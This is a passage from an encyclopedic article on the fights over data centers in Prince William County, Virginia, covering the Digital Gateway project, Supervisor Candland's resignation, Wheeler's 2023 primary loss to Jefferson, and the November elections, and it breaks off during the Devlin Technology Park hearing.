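# Data centers and the 2023 Board of Supervisors elections in Prince William County, Virginia

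## How the county decides on data centers, and the dispute before 2023

Prince William County, Virginia, lies about 30 miles southwest of Washington and has close to 487,000 residents. Its neighbor, Loudoun County, has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Data centers are large buildings that house computer servers and the cooling equipment and backup generators that keep them running. Developers began building them in Prince William too during the 2010s, and by 2021 residents were fighting over where the next ones should go. In June 2023, Ann Wheeler, the Democrat who chaired the Board of Supervisors and supported data centers, lost her party's primary to Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed the largest project. How much that year's elections could change depended on the board's powers and its earlier decisions.

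### The Board

The Board of County Supervisors (the Board) has eight members. Seven districts elect one supervisor each, and the whole county elects a chair at-large, who presides and has one vote. According to Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors* page, the Board sets the budget and local tax rates and approves land use decisions.

Democrats won five of the eight seats in 2019. The three Republicans were Pete Candland in Gainesville, Jeanine Lawson in Brentsville and Yesli Vega in Coles, Bristow Beat reported in *Prince William Local Results, Democrats Flip Board of County Supervisors*. Gainesville and Brentsville cover the western end of the county, where the most disputed projects were, so people living near those projects had Republican supervisors while Democrats from elsewhere held the majority. A motion fails on a 4–4 tie, so the three Republicans could block a project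 if they voted together and one Democrat joined them.

### The routes to approval

The approval a developer needs depends on the land. The shortest route is to build by right, which means that the zoning already allows the use and the supervisors do not vote on it. In May 2016 the Board created the Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District (the overlay district) to steer the industry toward places that already had the infrastructure, above all electric power. The district covered about 9,500 acres, according to Virginia Business' *Data mining* (2023). On land inside it with suitable office or industrial zoning, a developer needs little more than county staff's approval of the site plan. The Board redrew the map in 2019 and allowed denser building. In 2021 it asked staff to look for more land, including sites along high-voltage lines, according to Prince William County's *Data Center Opportunity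 Zone Overlay District Comprehensive Review*.

Outside the overlay district, a data center on land with the same kind of zoning needs a special use permit, which the Board grants case by case. In 2021, for example, applicants who wanted to put data centers on 45 acres of a partly built town center at Gainesville had to ask the Board to grant a permit and to change the conditions of an earlier rezoning. County staff and the Planning Commission, an advisory body, recommended approval.

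Approval takes longest for data centers on farmland. Since about 1999 the county had limited some 117,000 acres, or 52% of its land, to one home for every ten acres, and had restricted sewer lines there. Local people call much of this land the Rural Crescent. A data center there needs two Board votes. The first is on a comprehensive plan amendment, which changes the county's long-range land-use map. The map guides later decisions but does not permit any building. The second is on a rezoning, which changes what an owner may build on particular parcels. The steps are much the same for both. Planning staff circulate the application to other agencies and make a recommendation, the Planning Commission holds a hearing and makes its own recommendation, and the Board holds another hearing and votes. The Board can go against both recommendations, as it did when it approved the Digital Gateway rezonings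 in December 2023.

An election can change the outcome only if the Board still has a vote to take. New supervisors have no say over a by-right project unless they rewrite the ordinance. Prince William County's *Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District (DCOZOD)* page (2026) shows that the Board was still working on such a rewrite in the summer of 2026.

### The Digital Gateway

The Prince William Digital Gateway started with landowners on Pageland Lane, a country road beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two major Civil War battles. Mary Ann Ghadban, a land broker who owned property there, disliked data centers closing in on the area and decided to sell, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Prince William County residents look to sell land outside Gainesville*. By July 2020 she had a consultant's draft study of the corridor, Sandino's *Pageland Lane Technology Corridor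 Data Center Viability Report* (2020). Page Snyder, a 71-year-old owner who had lived in the same farmhouse all her life, told Reuters that she also wanted to sell, in a story The Star ran as *Rural US county split over multi-billion dollar datacentre boom* (2021).

In June 2021 the county accepted an application for 27 parcels, about 800 acres. The next month the Board agreed to consider it and widened the study to the whole corridor of 194 parcels and 2,139 acres. More than 200 landowners eventually joined. Some stood to make more than $1 million an acre, according to the National Parks Conservation Association's *Battle Lines*. Two data center developers sought to build there, Compass Datacenters and QTS, which is owned by the investment firm Blackstone. By the fall of 2022 the county had three rezoning applications covering about 1,640 acres.

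Prince William County's staff report (2022) described the plan sent to the Board. The plan capped building at 27 million square feet, slightly more than the total space of all the data centers then standing in Loudoun. About 1,320 acres would go to data centers and 808 to parks and open space. Buildings nearest the battlefield could be up to 45 feet tall, and those farther north up to 85 feet. Developers could build higher if they showed that the taller buildings would not harm the view from the park, or that they could offset the harm.

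### The arguments

Supporters talked mostly about taxes, and their argument had some merit. Prince William County's figures (2022) show that revenue from data centers rose from $5.9 million in 2012 to $79.9 million in 2021. Loudoun County was collecting over $500 million a year, according to WTOP's *Prince William data center revenue hits $100M mark* (2023). LSI Communications' *Benefits Analysis of PW Digital Gateway* (2022), a brochure for the project, reports that more than 80% of Prince William's general fund revenue depended on residential tax bills. The applicants' plan, Kitchen's *Prince William Digital Gateway Special Planning Area Corridor Plan* (2022), aimed to help the county reach a tax base that was 35% commercial.

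Estimates differed on how much money the Digital Gateway would bring in, and when. The applicants forecast $700 million a year. The county's deputy finance director, Tim Leclerc, estimated $400.5 million, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *Fairfax County officials ask Prince William County to reconsider PW Digital Gateway*. That was about half of the little over $800 million the county expected from all its real estate taxes in fiscal 2023, and supporters estimated that $229 million of it would go to schools each year. But Leclerc expected only $9.8 million in the first year and $204 million in the tenth. A critic named Lyver calculated that the county would see no positive net revenue before 2051, according to Bristow Beat's *Financial Study Predicts Prince William Digital Gateway Won't Provide Positive Tax Revenue*. Their findings differed partly because Leclerc estimated tax receipts,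 while Lyver estimated what would remain after costs. Leclerc also assumed the tax rates of the time, which the Board sets. In the spring of 2023 the Board raised the data center rate to $2.15 per $100 of assessed value, compared with $4.15 in Loudoun.

Supporters also pointed out that transmission lines and fiber-optic cable already ran through the corridor. Pageland Lane carried commuter traffic and, they said, was no longer rural. Without the project, they argued, owners could open breweries and event venues by right, and the county would get no parks or buffers in return. The two sides also disagreed about whether data centers needed this land. A county study found that the overlay district was running out of marketable sites. Opponents rejected that finding and cited another county-commissioned study, which by their account showed that the Board had already approved two to three times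 as many data centers as the market could support. Later forecasts weaken the opponents' claim. By the end of 2023, Dominion Energy, the state's largest electric utility, expected data centers' power demand in Virginia to more than quadruple by 2038.

The objection heard most widely outside the county was about the battlefield. Roughly 1,300 acres of a federally recognized historic district lie outside Manassas National Battlefield Park, along Pageland Lane. The county's Historical Commission found that at least 374 Confederate soldiers had died of measles in camps there in 1861, with no record that anyone had moved their graves. It wanted the southern part of the project site to become parkland. The park's superintendent called the project the "single greatest threat to Manassas National Battlefield Park in nearly three decades", and the filmmaker Ken Burns repeated those words in a letter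 to Wheeler, according to National Parks Traveler.

The argument about water was more mixed. Streams on the site feed the Occoquan Reservoir, which supplies drinking water to some 800,000 people, many of them in neighboring Fairfax County, and Fairfax planners asked Prince William to reconsider. A consultant for the opponents estimated that building on the first 812 acres would send at least 28,000 more tons of sediment and 200 million more gallons of stormwater into the watershed, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Prince William County Considers Land Use Changes That Encourage Sprawl*. The applicants answered that public sewers would replace septic systems, reducing pollution. There was less support for the fear that data centers would use up the county's water, since the 25 then operating used about 1.5% of the local water authority's supply on an average day and 3.9% at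 the peak.

To supply the electricity, Dominion would have to build new transmission lines, and all its customers would share the cost. Noise was the only complaint people could already check for themselves. Residents of Great Oak, a subdivision of 291 homes outside Manassas and several miles from Pageland Lane, described a constant roar and whir from nearby Amazon data centers, as Palermo reported in *Manassas neighborhood battles noise from data centers* (2022). In August 2022 about 100 people protested at an Amazon site about 600 feet from the homes, according to Potomac Local's *Protesters gather in Manassas to protest data center noise* (2022). The noise at Great Oak brought people into the dispute who had no particular stake in the battlefield or the Rural Crescent. For the Digital Gateway, county staff proposed limits of 60 decibels by day and 55 in the evening at the edge of residential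 land.

### The opposition groups

The Coalition to Protect Prince William County was the most combative group and had the longest history with the industry. Elena Schlossberg founded it in 2014 to fight a transmission line for an Amazon data center, and in 2022 the group led the drive to remove Candland from office. The Prince William Conservation Alliance argued for protecting the land. In February 2022, one of its writers warned that data centers threatened both of the county's national parks, since developers also wanted to build beside Prince William Forest Park in the east (Hosen, 2022).

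On November 4, 2021, the two groups and the National Parks Conservation Association briefed residents of Heritage Hunt, a community for older adults next to the Digital Gateway site. The residents formed a working group. According to their own account, *Reclaim PWC* (2023), they collected more than 1,000 signatures on a petition, helped to start a separate organization that hired a lawyer, and joined a lawsuit against the project. In a survey by the homeowners' association, two-thirds of respondents were willing to spend the association's money on litigation. The working group also gathered recall signatures and looked for candidates. Other associations complained only about noise. The county's HOA Roundtable and the Great Oak association brought that complaint to the Board in July 2022, as Dunn wrote in *Noise pollution from Prince William data center riles locals* (2022).

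The American Battlefield Trust, a national nonprofit that buys and protects battlefield land, owns property beside the site. The Trust says it opposed the plan for 18 months before the vote and that thousands of its members signed letters. It later sued the county. Its president has said more than once, including in the American Battlefield Trust's appeal to members (2025), that the group opposes only this location, not data centers in general.

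Republican supervisors Lawson and Vega opposed the project, while the Democrats on the Board favored it or kept quiet. Among residents, both Republicans and Democrats opposed it and joined the campaign to remove Candland.

### The November 2022 vote and Candland's resignation

Planning staff and the Planning Commission recommended the comprehensive plan amendment, with changes on noise and the environment. The Board opened its hearing at 7:30 p.m. on November 1, 2022, and hundreds of people waited through the night to speak. The supervisors voted just before nine the next morning, as Potomac Local reported in *Supervisors approve Prince William Digital Gateway comp plan amendment*. All five Democrats voted yes, and Lawson and Vega voted no.

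Victor Angry, the Democrat who made the motion, wanted a larger commercial tax base and admitted that the payoff was distant: "I could be out of office when all this money starts flying in." Lawson called the plan a "bold pillage of environmentally sensitive land". Vega complained that its protections had "no teeth" because a comprehensive plan only recommends, according to Royal Examiner's *Prince William approves Digital Gateway plan to meet rising data center demand*. She was right that the plan was only advisory, so even after its approval, QTS and Compass could not build anything until the Board voted on their rezonings.

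The timing of that second vote mattered because all eight seats were up for election in November 2023. The county had first aimed to vote on the amendment in March 2022, and the Heritage Hunt residents claimed to have delayed it by eight months, pushing the project into the election cycle. They probably helped, but according to the county's *PW Digital Gateway* page, the applicants also submitted five versions of their proposal between November 2021 and September 2022, which alone would have taken up much of the time.

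Wheeler voted despite criticism over Blackstone stock she had once held. Commonwealth's Attorney Amy Ashworth, the county's elected chief prosecutor, had found no conflict that barred her. Candland, who had represented Gainesville since winning the seat in 2011, signed papers in October 2021 to add his own property to the Digital Gateway. He and his wife were among 19 homeowners in their neighborhood who joined, and the couple contracted to sell their house and five acres to Compass, according to the Prince William Times (2023). Candland said that the prospect of a "data center alley" next door had left him no choice. Because he had joined, he could not vote on the project, which left the district where it would stand without a vote on it.

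Schlossberg's coalition began its drive to recall Supervisor Pete Candland in June 2022. In Virginia, a judge rather than the voters decides a recall. The coalition needed 1,796 signatures to ask the circuit court for a trial, according to InsideNoVa's *Recall effort launched against Prince William Supervisor Pete Candland* (2022). Also according to the article, Candland's recusal meant the project's opponents on the Board needed two Democrats to join them instead of one. Candland supported the project, and its opponents won over no Democrats in the November vote, so his absence did not decide the outcome.

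On December 9, Candland received a second opinion from Ashworth. It barred him from every vote on the comprehensive plan, and from every vote on any data center in the county until the Board had settled the Digital Gateway rezonings. The next day, he announced that he would resign on December 16. In his letter, which Bristow Beat printed in *Gainesville Supervisor Pete Candland Resigns Effective Friday* (2022), he disputed part of the opinion but wrote that it left him unable to represent his district effectively. Gainesville voters would choose a replacement at a special election to serve the remaining year or so of his term.

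## The February special election and the June 2023 primaries

### Gainesville, February 21

Candland's resignation left Gainesville without a supervisor for two months, until voters filled the seat on February 21, 2023. Prince William's board is the only local governing body in Virginia that state law bars from appointing a temporary replacement except in rare cases, according to InsideNoVa's *Coalition launches recall effort for Prince William County Board Chair Wheeler* (2022).

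The Republicans chose Bob Weir, a Haymarket town councilor, at a party meeting in January. He beat a former school board member and a civil engineer, according to InsideNoVa's *Weir wins GOP nomination for vacant seat on Prince William Board* (2023). Bristow Beat reported that Weir belonged to Schlossberg's coalition, had sat on the county's working group on the overlay district, and had been an expert witness in a state case about a Dominion application. He promised to oppose the Digital Gateway and to keep data centers out of residential areas. His Democratic opponent, Kerensa Sumers, argued that nobody could lead a county that size by always saying no.

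A hearing two weeks before the election probably helped Weir. On February 7, the Board took up a rezoning for the Devlin Technology Park, a proposal for 14 data centers beside hundreds of homes in Bristow. Ninety residents spoke against it. The five people who spoke for it all represented labor unions, according to the Potomac Local News opinion piece *Weir’s landslide election a referendum on data centers* (2023). The meeting ran until 2:30 a.m. The Republicans moved to deny the rezoning, the Democrats defeated the motion, and the landowner then asked for a postponement. Some of the residents who had once fought a plan for housing on the site said they would now prefer the houses.

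Weir beat Sumers by 4,261 votes to 2,851, or 59.8% to 40.0%, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Member Board of Supervisors (GAINESVILLE DISTRICT)* (2023). His lead was just under 20 points, not the 30 reported in Potomac Local News' *Weir elected to Board of Supervisors*. Including absentee ballots, which the department sorted by precinct, Weir won the Heritage Hunt precinct by 1,187 to 365, which accounted for more than half of his lead. In Catharpin, beside the Digital Gateway land, Sumers led 464 to 406. Bristow Beat attributed the close vote there to landowners who hoped to sell. If that is right, the people nearest the project split between those who would be paid for their land and those who would stay and live next to the buildings.

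The Potomac Local News piece called the election a referendum on data centers and said that Democrats had crossed party lines. It described conversations with conservationists who had worked for Democratic candidates for years but this time voted for Weir and even took part in his nomination. This is one person's account, and a Republican did not need Democratic votes to hold a seat that Candland had held since 2011. Turnout was also low, with about 7,100 people voting, compared with roughly 18,000 in 2019. The 2019 figure is an estimate based on the number of signatures required to recall Candland.

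The Democrats kept their majority. But Weir, unlike Candland, could vote on data centers, so the opponents again needed only one Democrat to block a project.

### Wheeler and Jefferson

Wheeler, who was 61 and lived in Haymarket, ran for a second term on higher pay for teachers and police and more money for county services. She also took credit for that spring's increase in the data center tax rate. Prince William County's *Prince William Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY 2024 Budget* records the earlier rate as $1.65. The idea for the increase had come from the Republicans, and Wheeler had been slow to accept it, according to Bristow Beat's *Deshundra Jefferson Wins Victory Over Ann Wheeler*.

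Jefferson, 47, was a former journalist who worked in communications and took a commuter bus to her job in Washington. She had entered the 2019 primary for the same office and withdrawn after spending $7,281, according to the Virginia Public Access Project, a nonprofit that compiles campaign records, though news reports called her a first-time candidate. Wheeler had therefore won the 2019 nomination without a vote, and June 2023 was the first time Democrats could choose between the two.

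Jefferson said she was running to slow the "overdevelopment" of data centers, the Prince William Times (2023) reported. She opposed both the Digital Gateway and the Devlin Technology Park, but not the whole industry. She told Bisnow, a commercial real estate publication, that she wanted to work with developers to find suitable land (*Why A Local Primary Election Upset Could Mean Big Changes*).

Jefferson also proposed taxing data centers at higher rates, closer to those in neighboring Loudoun and Fauquier counties. Matching Loudoun's $4.15 would have nearly doubled the rate the Board had just adopted. In her platform, as summarized on the *Deshundra L. Jefferson* page of the voter guide BallotReady, she complained that residents carried the tax burden while data centers got "huge tax breaks". "What benefit are we really getting?" she asked in an Associated Press report carried by WTVR, *Backlash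 to data centers prompts political upset in northern Virginia*. The tax proposal gave her something to offer voters who lived far from any proposed site and might otherwise have welcomed the revenue.

Apart from data centers, the two candidates held similar positions on most issues. Both supported unions and public schools, and both were socially liberal. Their clearest other difference was over the county's tax on restaurant meals, which Jefferson opposed because she thought it hurt families and small businesses.

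### The Democratic result

Jefferson beat Wheeler on June 20 by 13,496 votes to 12,231 (52.5% to 47.5%), a margin of 1,265 votes, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *2023 Chairman of the Board of Supervisors Democratic Primary*.

Jefferson beat Wheeler with much less money. Wheeler spent $358,414, or about $29 per vote, and Jefferson spent $62,522, or less than $5 per vote, according to the Virginia Public Access Project. Jefferson watched the results at her house with only a few supporters. "I am in shock," she told the Prince William Times (2023). She said she had been running against the whole Democratic Party as well as an incumbent.

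Jefferson's votes came disproportionately from the west of the county. The Gainesville and Brentsville districts had higher turnout than elsewhere in the county and gave her wider margins, while Wheeler won eastern precincts more narrowly. This pattern emerged after the county traced more than 14,000 absentee ballots from the two parties' primaries to the voters' home precincts. Kiser quoted the finding from the Prince William Times in *Gainesville, Brentsville absentee voters fueled Jefferson’s upset win*.

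Bristow Beat singled out two precincts, reporting that Jefferson had an "incredible lead" in Heritage Hunt, next to the Digital Gateway site, and won by a "huge margin" in Chris Yung, where the Devlin Technology Park would stand. It gave no vote counts for either, so their share of the 1,265 is unknown. A single precinct could still have mattered a good deal, since more than 1,500 people had voted in Heritage Hunt in February.

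### The Republican primary

The Republicans also had a primary for chair that day, and data centers dominated it too. Jeanine Lawson, the Brentsville supervisor, faced Kenneth Knarr, a former Marine who owned land on Pageland Lane. Kiser (2023) reported in *Lawson wins GOP nomination for Prince William Sups Chair At-large* that Knarr had agreed to sell the land to data center developers and argued that the buildings would bring the county more revenue. He was one of the more outspoken landowners in the group selling together, according to Bristow Beat's *Pageland Resident Announces Run for Chair of Prince William Board of Supervisors*.

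Lawson won by 10,989 votes to 2,521, or 81.3% to 18.7%. She spent $110,863 and Knarr spent $56,334, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Jeanine Lawson* page. Knarr would have struggled whatever voters thought about land use, so the result does not show that four in five Republicans rejected data centers. He had given more than $10,000 to local Democrats, including Wheeler, and the chair of the county Republican committee doubted that he was a Republican, as Bristow Beat's *Prince William County Republican Committee Chair Joins Voices Opposing Knarr's Campaign* reported. He also stood to make about $1 million an acre if the Board approved the Digital Gateway.

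Lawson's own record was mixed. She had voted for data centers before the public turned against them, and she still supported them in industrial areas. When the Prince William Times asked her about this, she said that developers used to ask for quiet buildings 30 feet high but now wanted 110-foot ones in plain sight. She said comparing the old applications with the new was "like the Geico gecko to Godzilla". Her explanation has some merit, although political calculation may also have played a part. The county Republican committee had resolved in July 2022 to make data centers in rural areas a central issue of the 2023 campaign. Lawson's opening statement also attacked rising tax bills and the number of homicides in the county, according to the Prince William Times' *Republican Jeanine Lawson announces her bid for Prince William board chair* (2023).

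### Why Wheeler lost

Most press accounts attributed Wheeler's defeat to data centers, and the geography of the vote is the best evidence for this. Jefferson did best where people expected to live beside data centers. She had no hometown advantage there, since she lived in Montclair, in the east, and Wheeler lived in the west.

Turnout is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It was higher in Gainesville and Brentsville, in the west, even though eastern Democrats had two competitive state Senate primaries to draw them to the polls and Danica Roem already had the party's Senate nomination in the west. The comparison is rough because the reported turnout seems to cover both parties, and western Republicans had a Senate primary of their own.

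Wheeler disagreed. In a statement that NBC Washington (2023) printed in full, she said that "to attribute Tuesday's outcome only to data centers" was to misunderstand how the county had changed. She argued that many new people had gained a say in county affairs since 2019, and that forces that wanted to take the county backward had used data centers to rally their base. She added, correctly, that Jefferson did not oppose data centers as such.

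Wheeler's explanation is weak because voters who disliked the Democrats' wider program had little reason to replace her with another Democrat who shared most of it. They could vote for Lawson in the Republican primary instead. Her explanation is most plausible if a fair number of conservatives voted in the Democratic primary to remove her.

Virginians do not register by party, and any registered voter may vote in either party's primary, though not in both on the same day. Opponents of data centers had also organized across party lines. Leaders of the HOA Roundtable, the alliance of homeowners' associations, endorsed Jefferson in the Democratic primary and Lawson in the Republican one. Since Lawson looked certain to win, a Republican who cared mainly about data centers could have more influence by voting for Jefferson.

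Republican crossover voting in the June Democratic primary is plausible but undocumented. Bristow Beat wrote that Jefferson attracted liberals and independents who did not think of themselves as party Democrats, which is different from saying that Republicans crossed over. Only 1,265 crossover voters, one ballot in twenty, would have been enough to account for her whole margin. The state keeps records of who voted in which primary, so a comparison with earlier years could show how many June voters usually took a Republican ballot.

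Wheeler's investments hurt her too. Schlossberg's coalition began a recall drive against her in July 2022, a month after it set out to recall Candland. Its petition accused her of taking part in votes and closed meetings about companies whose stock she owned. Virginia requires local officials to disclose their holdings every year, but only in broad ranges, and nobody has to check the forms. InsideNoVa found that Wheeler's first form, from 2020, listed holdings worth a total of $30,000 to $300,000 in at least six companies with ties to data centers or technology.

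The form for the end of 2021 listed at least 13 companies. Her stakes in Apple, Amazon and Microsoft were worth between $50,001 and $250,000 each. Her stakes in ten others, including Nvidia and Blackstone, were worth between $5,001 and $50,000 each. Those ranges add up to between $200,000 and $1.25 million, a little less than the total InsideNoVa gave. The other seven supervisors reported little or no stock beyond ordinary retirement plans.

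Some of the companies had only a loose connection to the dispute, and Blackstone, the owner of QTS, was among the smaller holdings. Ashworth's office told WUSA9 that it was "looking into the matter", and she found no conflict that barred Wheeler from voting. But the shares gave people who already disliked Wheeler's votes a reason to distrust her motives. Jefferson raised them in her campaign, along with Wheeler's donations from developers, and so did *We can correct the course of Prince William County’s future* (2023), an opinion piece in Potomac Local News the day before the primary.

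The recall was unlikely to succeed. Because the whole county elects the chair, the coalition needed 11,209 signatures, six times as many as for Candland. Demonstrators in Bristow were still signing the petition in September 2022, according to Potomac Local News' *Data center protest planned at government center ahead of 2 key votes* (2022). Wheeler was still in office at the time of the primary. Neither the recall nor the stock complaint is a separate explanation from data centers, since both were about her votes on them.

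Taxes are more likely to have been a separate cause. The Board's Democrats had introduced the meals tax without a public hearing and despite a $30 million surplus, according to the Potomac Local News piece on Weir's victory, and homeowners' property tax bills had gone up every year for a decade. Residents paid these taxes in the east as well as the west, so taxes cannot easily explain why Jefferson did so much better in Gainesville and Brentsville, but they may help explain why Wheeler's leads elsewhere were so thin. Wheeler was the incumbent and had nearly six times as much money as Jefferson, so she might have expected to make up her western losses in the east.

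Two other Democrats who had voted for the Digital Gateway, Andrea Bailey and Victor Angry, also faced primary challengers that day, and both won, according to Kiser (2023), *2023 Primary Election results*. Supporting the project therefore did not always lead to defeat. Angry, who had made the motion to approve it, won by just 109 votes, 1,981 to 1,872, despite spending more than twice as much as his opponent, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Prince William County Supervisor* page for his Neabsco district. Voters there may have been upset about data centers or taxes, or ready for someone new, but the vote totals can't show which.

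The electorate was small, which made an organized minority more powerful. Turnout was low in most of Virginia's legislative primaries that day, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Two Measures of Primary Turnout*. In Prince William, 25,727 people voted in the Democratic primary for chair, about a fifth of the 120,442 who would vote for that office in November, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *2023 Chairman of the Board of Supervisors General Election*. Still, turnout was not unusually low for a Democratic primary in the county. Only 14,239 people had voted in the one for chief prosecutor four years earlier, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *2019 Commonwealth's Attorney Democratic Primary*.

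No exit poll or survey of the primary's voters is known, so it is unclear what share of Jefferson's supporters chose her because of data centers. Jefferson said many voters she met saw the issue as a sign that the government listened to companies more than to residents. If so, opposition to data centers expressed a broader complaint, and asking voters for one reason might not have settled the question. Wheeler would probably have won without the dispute, but the race was so close that a little less anger about taxes or a slightly different turnout might have let her win despite it.

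### Reactions

The opponents thought Wheeler's loss would matter beyond the primary. Schlossberg said it "should send a shockwave to the industry" and hoped the other Democratic supervisors would conclude that supporting data centers lost votes. Mack Haddow, president of the Oak Valley homeowners' association, warned that those supervisors could expect the same result in November if they did not start listening.

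People in the industry were calmer. Chuck Kuhn, a developer who had bought an 82-acre campground in Gainesville the month before with plans for nearly 1.8 million square feet of data centers, told Bisnow that the election would change where companies built, but he would not say that it helped or hurt. He blamed the public's mood on a few operators who had been slow to respond to complaints. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the industry could still make a strong case to local officials about tax revenue. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, stood by a $35 billion agreement with Amazon to build data centers in Virginia, stressing that they would be spread around the state.

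Bisnow pointed out that the most disputed projects had been passing the Board 5–3 and that both nominees for chair wanted tighter limits. If votes from the other seats stayed the same and the new chair voted with the opponents, such projects would fail on a 4–4 tie. More than 24 million square feet of proposed data centers were in the county's pipeline, and the largest projects still needed rezonings.

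But the new chair would not take office until January 2024. Wheeler promised to support Jefferson in the general election and remained chair, with her majority intact. Within days of the primary, opponents were asking her to leave further decisions on data centers to the next Board.

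## The November 2023 elections and the outgoing Board's last votes

### The July moratorium vote

Lawson turned the opponents' request into a resolution. It would have kept the Board from "scheduling any land use public hearings" during the lame-duck period between the election on November 7, 2023, and the end of the Board's term on December 31, according to WUSA9 (2023). On July 11, three weeks after the primary, the five Democrats voted it down, 5–3.

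Weir said such pauses were standard in Fairfax and Stafford counties, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors kill measure that could have delayed vote*. Wheeler acknowledged that Prince William had once observed them too, but said boards since 2019 had not and that a moratorium was not good governance. Lawson had proposed similar pauses in 2015 and 2019. When they failed, she took part in the land-use votes, DCist reported, which gave her critics some grounds for calling the new resolution a campaign move.

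Angry objected on principle, saying he had sworn to serve four years and would make decisions in all of them. Bailey worried that stopping every land-use hearing could delay shops, housing and a planned commuter rail station in her Potomac district. Jefferson spoke for the resolution but asked the Board to limit it to data centers near homes, schools and parkland because she too feared that the wider wording could delay affordable housing, as Bristow Beat's *Deshundra Jefferson Agrees Lame Duck Board Should Not Vote* reported. The Democrats still voted no.

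Some landowners dreaded another delay. Lelia Bartruff, who lived on Pageland Lane, told the Board that whenever something broke in her house, her family had to guess whether a proper repair was worth the money.

Weir wrongly thought the moratorium would hardly affect the Digital Gateway, because the applications would not be ready until "well into next year". He also wrongly warned that several supervisors were "skating on thin ice" with voters.

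### The race for chair

Jefferson beat Lawson in the November race for chair by 62,267 votes to 57,740, or 51.7% to 47.9%, according to the Virginia Department of Elections. Both candidates opposed the Digital Gateway.

Jefferson and Lawson differed mostly by party. Jefferson campaigned on the cost of living, school funding, and crime, which she proposed to fight with collective bargaining for police and other first responders and summer jobs for at-risk teenagers, according to the Prince William Times (2023). Her platform on BallotReady also suggested issuing bonds to speed up school construction. Lawson had opened her campaign by focusing on tax bills and homicides. They were closer on taxes than their party labels suggest, since Jefferson and the Board's Republicans had both proposed higher taxes on data centers.

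The one difference between Jefferson and Lawson that mattered to the dispute was their parties' positions. As a speaker had said at the July meeting, every other Democrat on the Board had voted for the 2022 plan amendment, so Jefferson would preside over party colleagues who disagreed with her, while Lawson's party was united. A resident who cared only about stopping the Digital Gateway could reasonably have preferred Lawson.

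Jefferson won anyway, and party loyalty probably explains much of the win. It can't explain everything, because voters also reelected a Republican sheriff, Glen Hill, by a comfortable margin. But the vote totals don't show how many people liked Jefferson's position on data centers and how many just wanted a Democrat.

### The district seats

All four Democratic district supervisors who had voted for the plan amendment kept their seats, and the party kept its 5–3 majority. The table lists each winner's election result and record on the Digital Gateway, including the December 2023 rezoning vote.

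| Seat | Winner | Result | Record on the Digital Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair at-large | Deshundra Jefferson (D) | 62,267 to 57,740 over Jeanine Lawson (R) | Opposed it; not yet on the Board |
| Brentsville | Tom Gordy (R) | 53.6% to 45.8% over Jim Gehlsen (D), preliminary | Not yet on the Board |
| Coles | Yesli Vega (R) | 10,177 to 8,254 over Idris O'Connor (D) | No in 2022, no in 2023 |
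| Gainesville | Bob Weir (R) | 17,862 (95.9%), no named opponent | Not on the Board in 2022, no in 2023 |
| Neabsco | Victor Angry (D) | 9,545 (93.9%), no named opponent | Yes in 2022, yes in 2023 |
| Occoquan | Kenny Boddye (D) | 10,063 to 8,629 over Karla Justice (R) | Yes in 2022, abstained in 2023 |
| Potomac | Andrea Bailey (D) | 10,322 to 5,424 over Verndell Robinson (R) | Yes in 2022, yes in 2023 |
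| Woodbridge | Margaret Franklin (D) | 6,578 to 3,818 over Jeannie LaCroix (R) | Yes in 2022, yes in 2023 |

The Occoquan figures and the Virginia Department of Elections' Neabsco figures come from the department's *2023 Board of Supervisors General Election*. The Woodbridge figures come from its *2023 Board of Supervisors Special General Election*. The Brentsville percentages are from Bristow Beat's election-night report, with 99% of precincts reporting. The rest come from the Virginia Public Access Project's pages *Andrea Bailey*, *Yesli Vega* and *2023 Prince William County Supervisor (Gainesville)*.

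Occoquan was the district Republicans had the best chance of taking. Winning either that seat or the chair would have given them a 4–4 split, and winning both would have given them control. Boddye had taken the seat in 2019 by 322 votes. In 2023, a year after voting for the plan amendment, he won by 1,434. He spent $393,635 to Justice's $148,138, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Kenny Boddye* page, so the bigger margin may owe more to money and incumbency than to his record on land use.

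Robinson and LaCroix had spoken for the moratorium in July, and both lost by more than 25 points. Angry, who had survived his primary by 109 votes, had no named opponent on the November ballot. The revolt that removed Wheeler did not spread to the four Democrats, but their wins are weak evidence that voters endorsed data centers. All four represented districts away from Pageland Lane, and their voters had plenty of other reasons to choose a Democrat.

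### Campaign money

Opponents often attributed the Democrats' votes to their donors. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members would wire the data centers, gave the five Democrats $130,000 in 2023, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William soon to be new data center king* (2023). Boddye received $49,000 of that, more than from any other donor. Stanley Martin, the homebuilder behind the Devlin Technology Park, gave the same five supervisors a combined $55,000, according to NBC Washington's *Prince William Co. leaders approve disputed data center rezoning plan*.

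The developer and landowners behind another proposal, the Mid-County Industrial Park, also gave tens of thousands of dollars to three supervisors' campaigns within a year, according to a Prince William Times story that Potomac Local News summarized. That period may not match the 2023 campaign exactly.

The donors probably backed supervisors who already agreed with them, rather than buying anyone's vote. The Democratic majority had not rejected any data center rezoning since taking office in 2020, well before the 2023 donations. Boddye, the main recipient of the union's money, was also the only Democrat who did not vote for the Digital Gateway rezonings in December. The donations still mattered because they helped those supervisors stay in office.

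### Devlin, November 28–29

The Devlin Technology Park proposal returned to the Board three weeks after the election. The Prince William Times (2023) reported that it had been on hold for nine months, since the February hearing. Stanley Martin, which had once planned 514 homes on the 270-acre site in Bristow, now wanted to build up to nine data centers there, totaling about 4.2 million square feet. Since February, it had widened the buffers and offered the county 85 acres behind Chris Yung Elementary School for a park, with $5 million to build and run it.

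About 70 people spoke in person and roughly as many online, nearly all against the project, according to Bristow Beat's *Prince William Board Approves Bristow's Devlin Tech Park Despite Resident Outcry*. Opponents objected to noise, diesel fumes and 80-foot buildings near two schools. The few speakers in favor talked about jobs. Aaron Bast, of Ironworkers Local 5, told NBC Washington that the site could keep his members busy for ten years.

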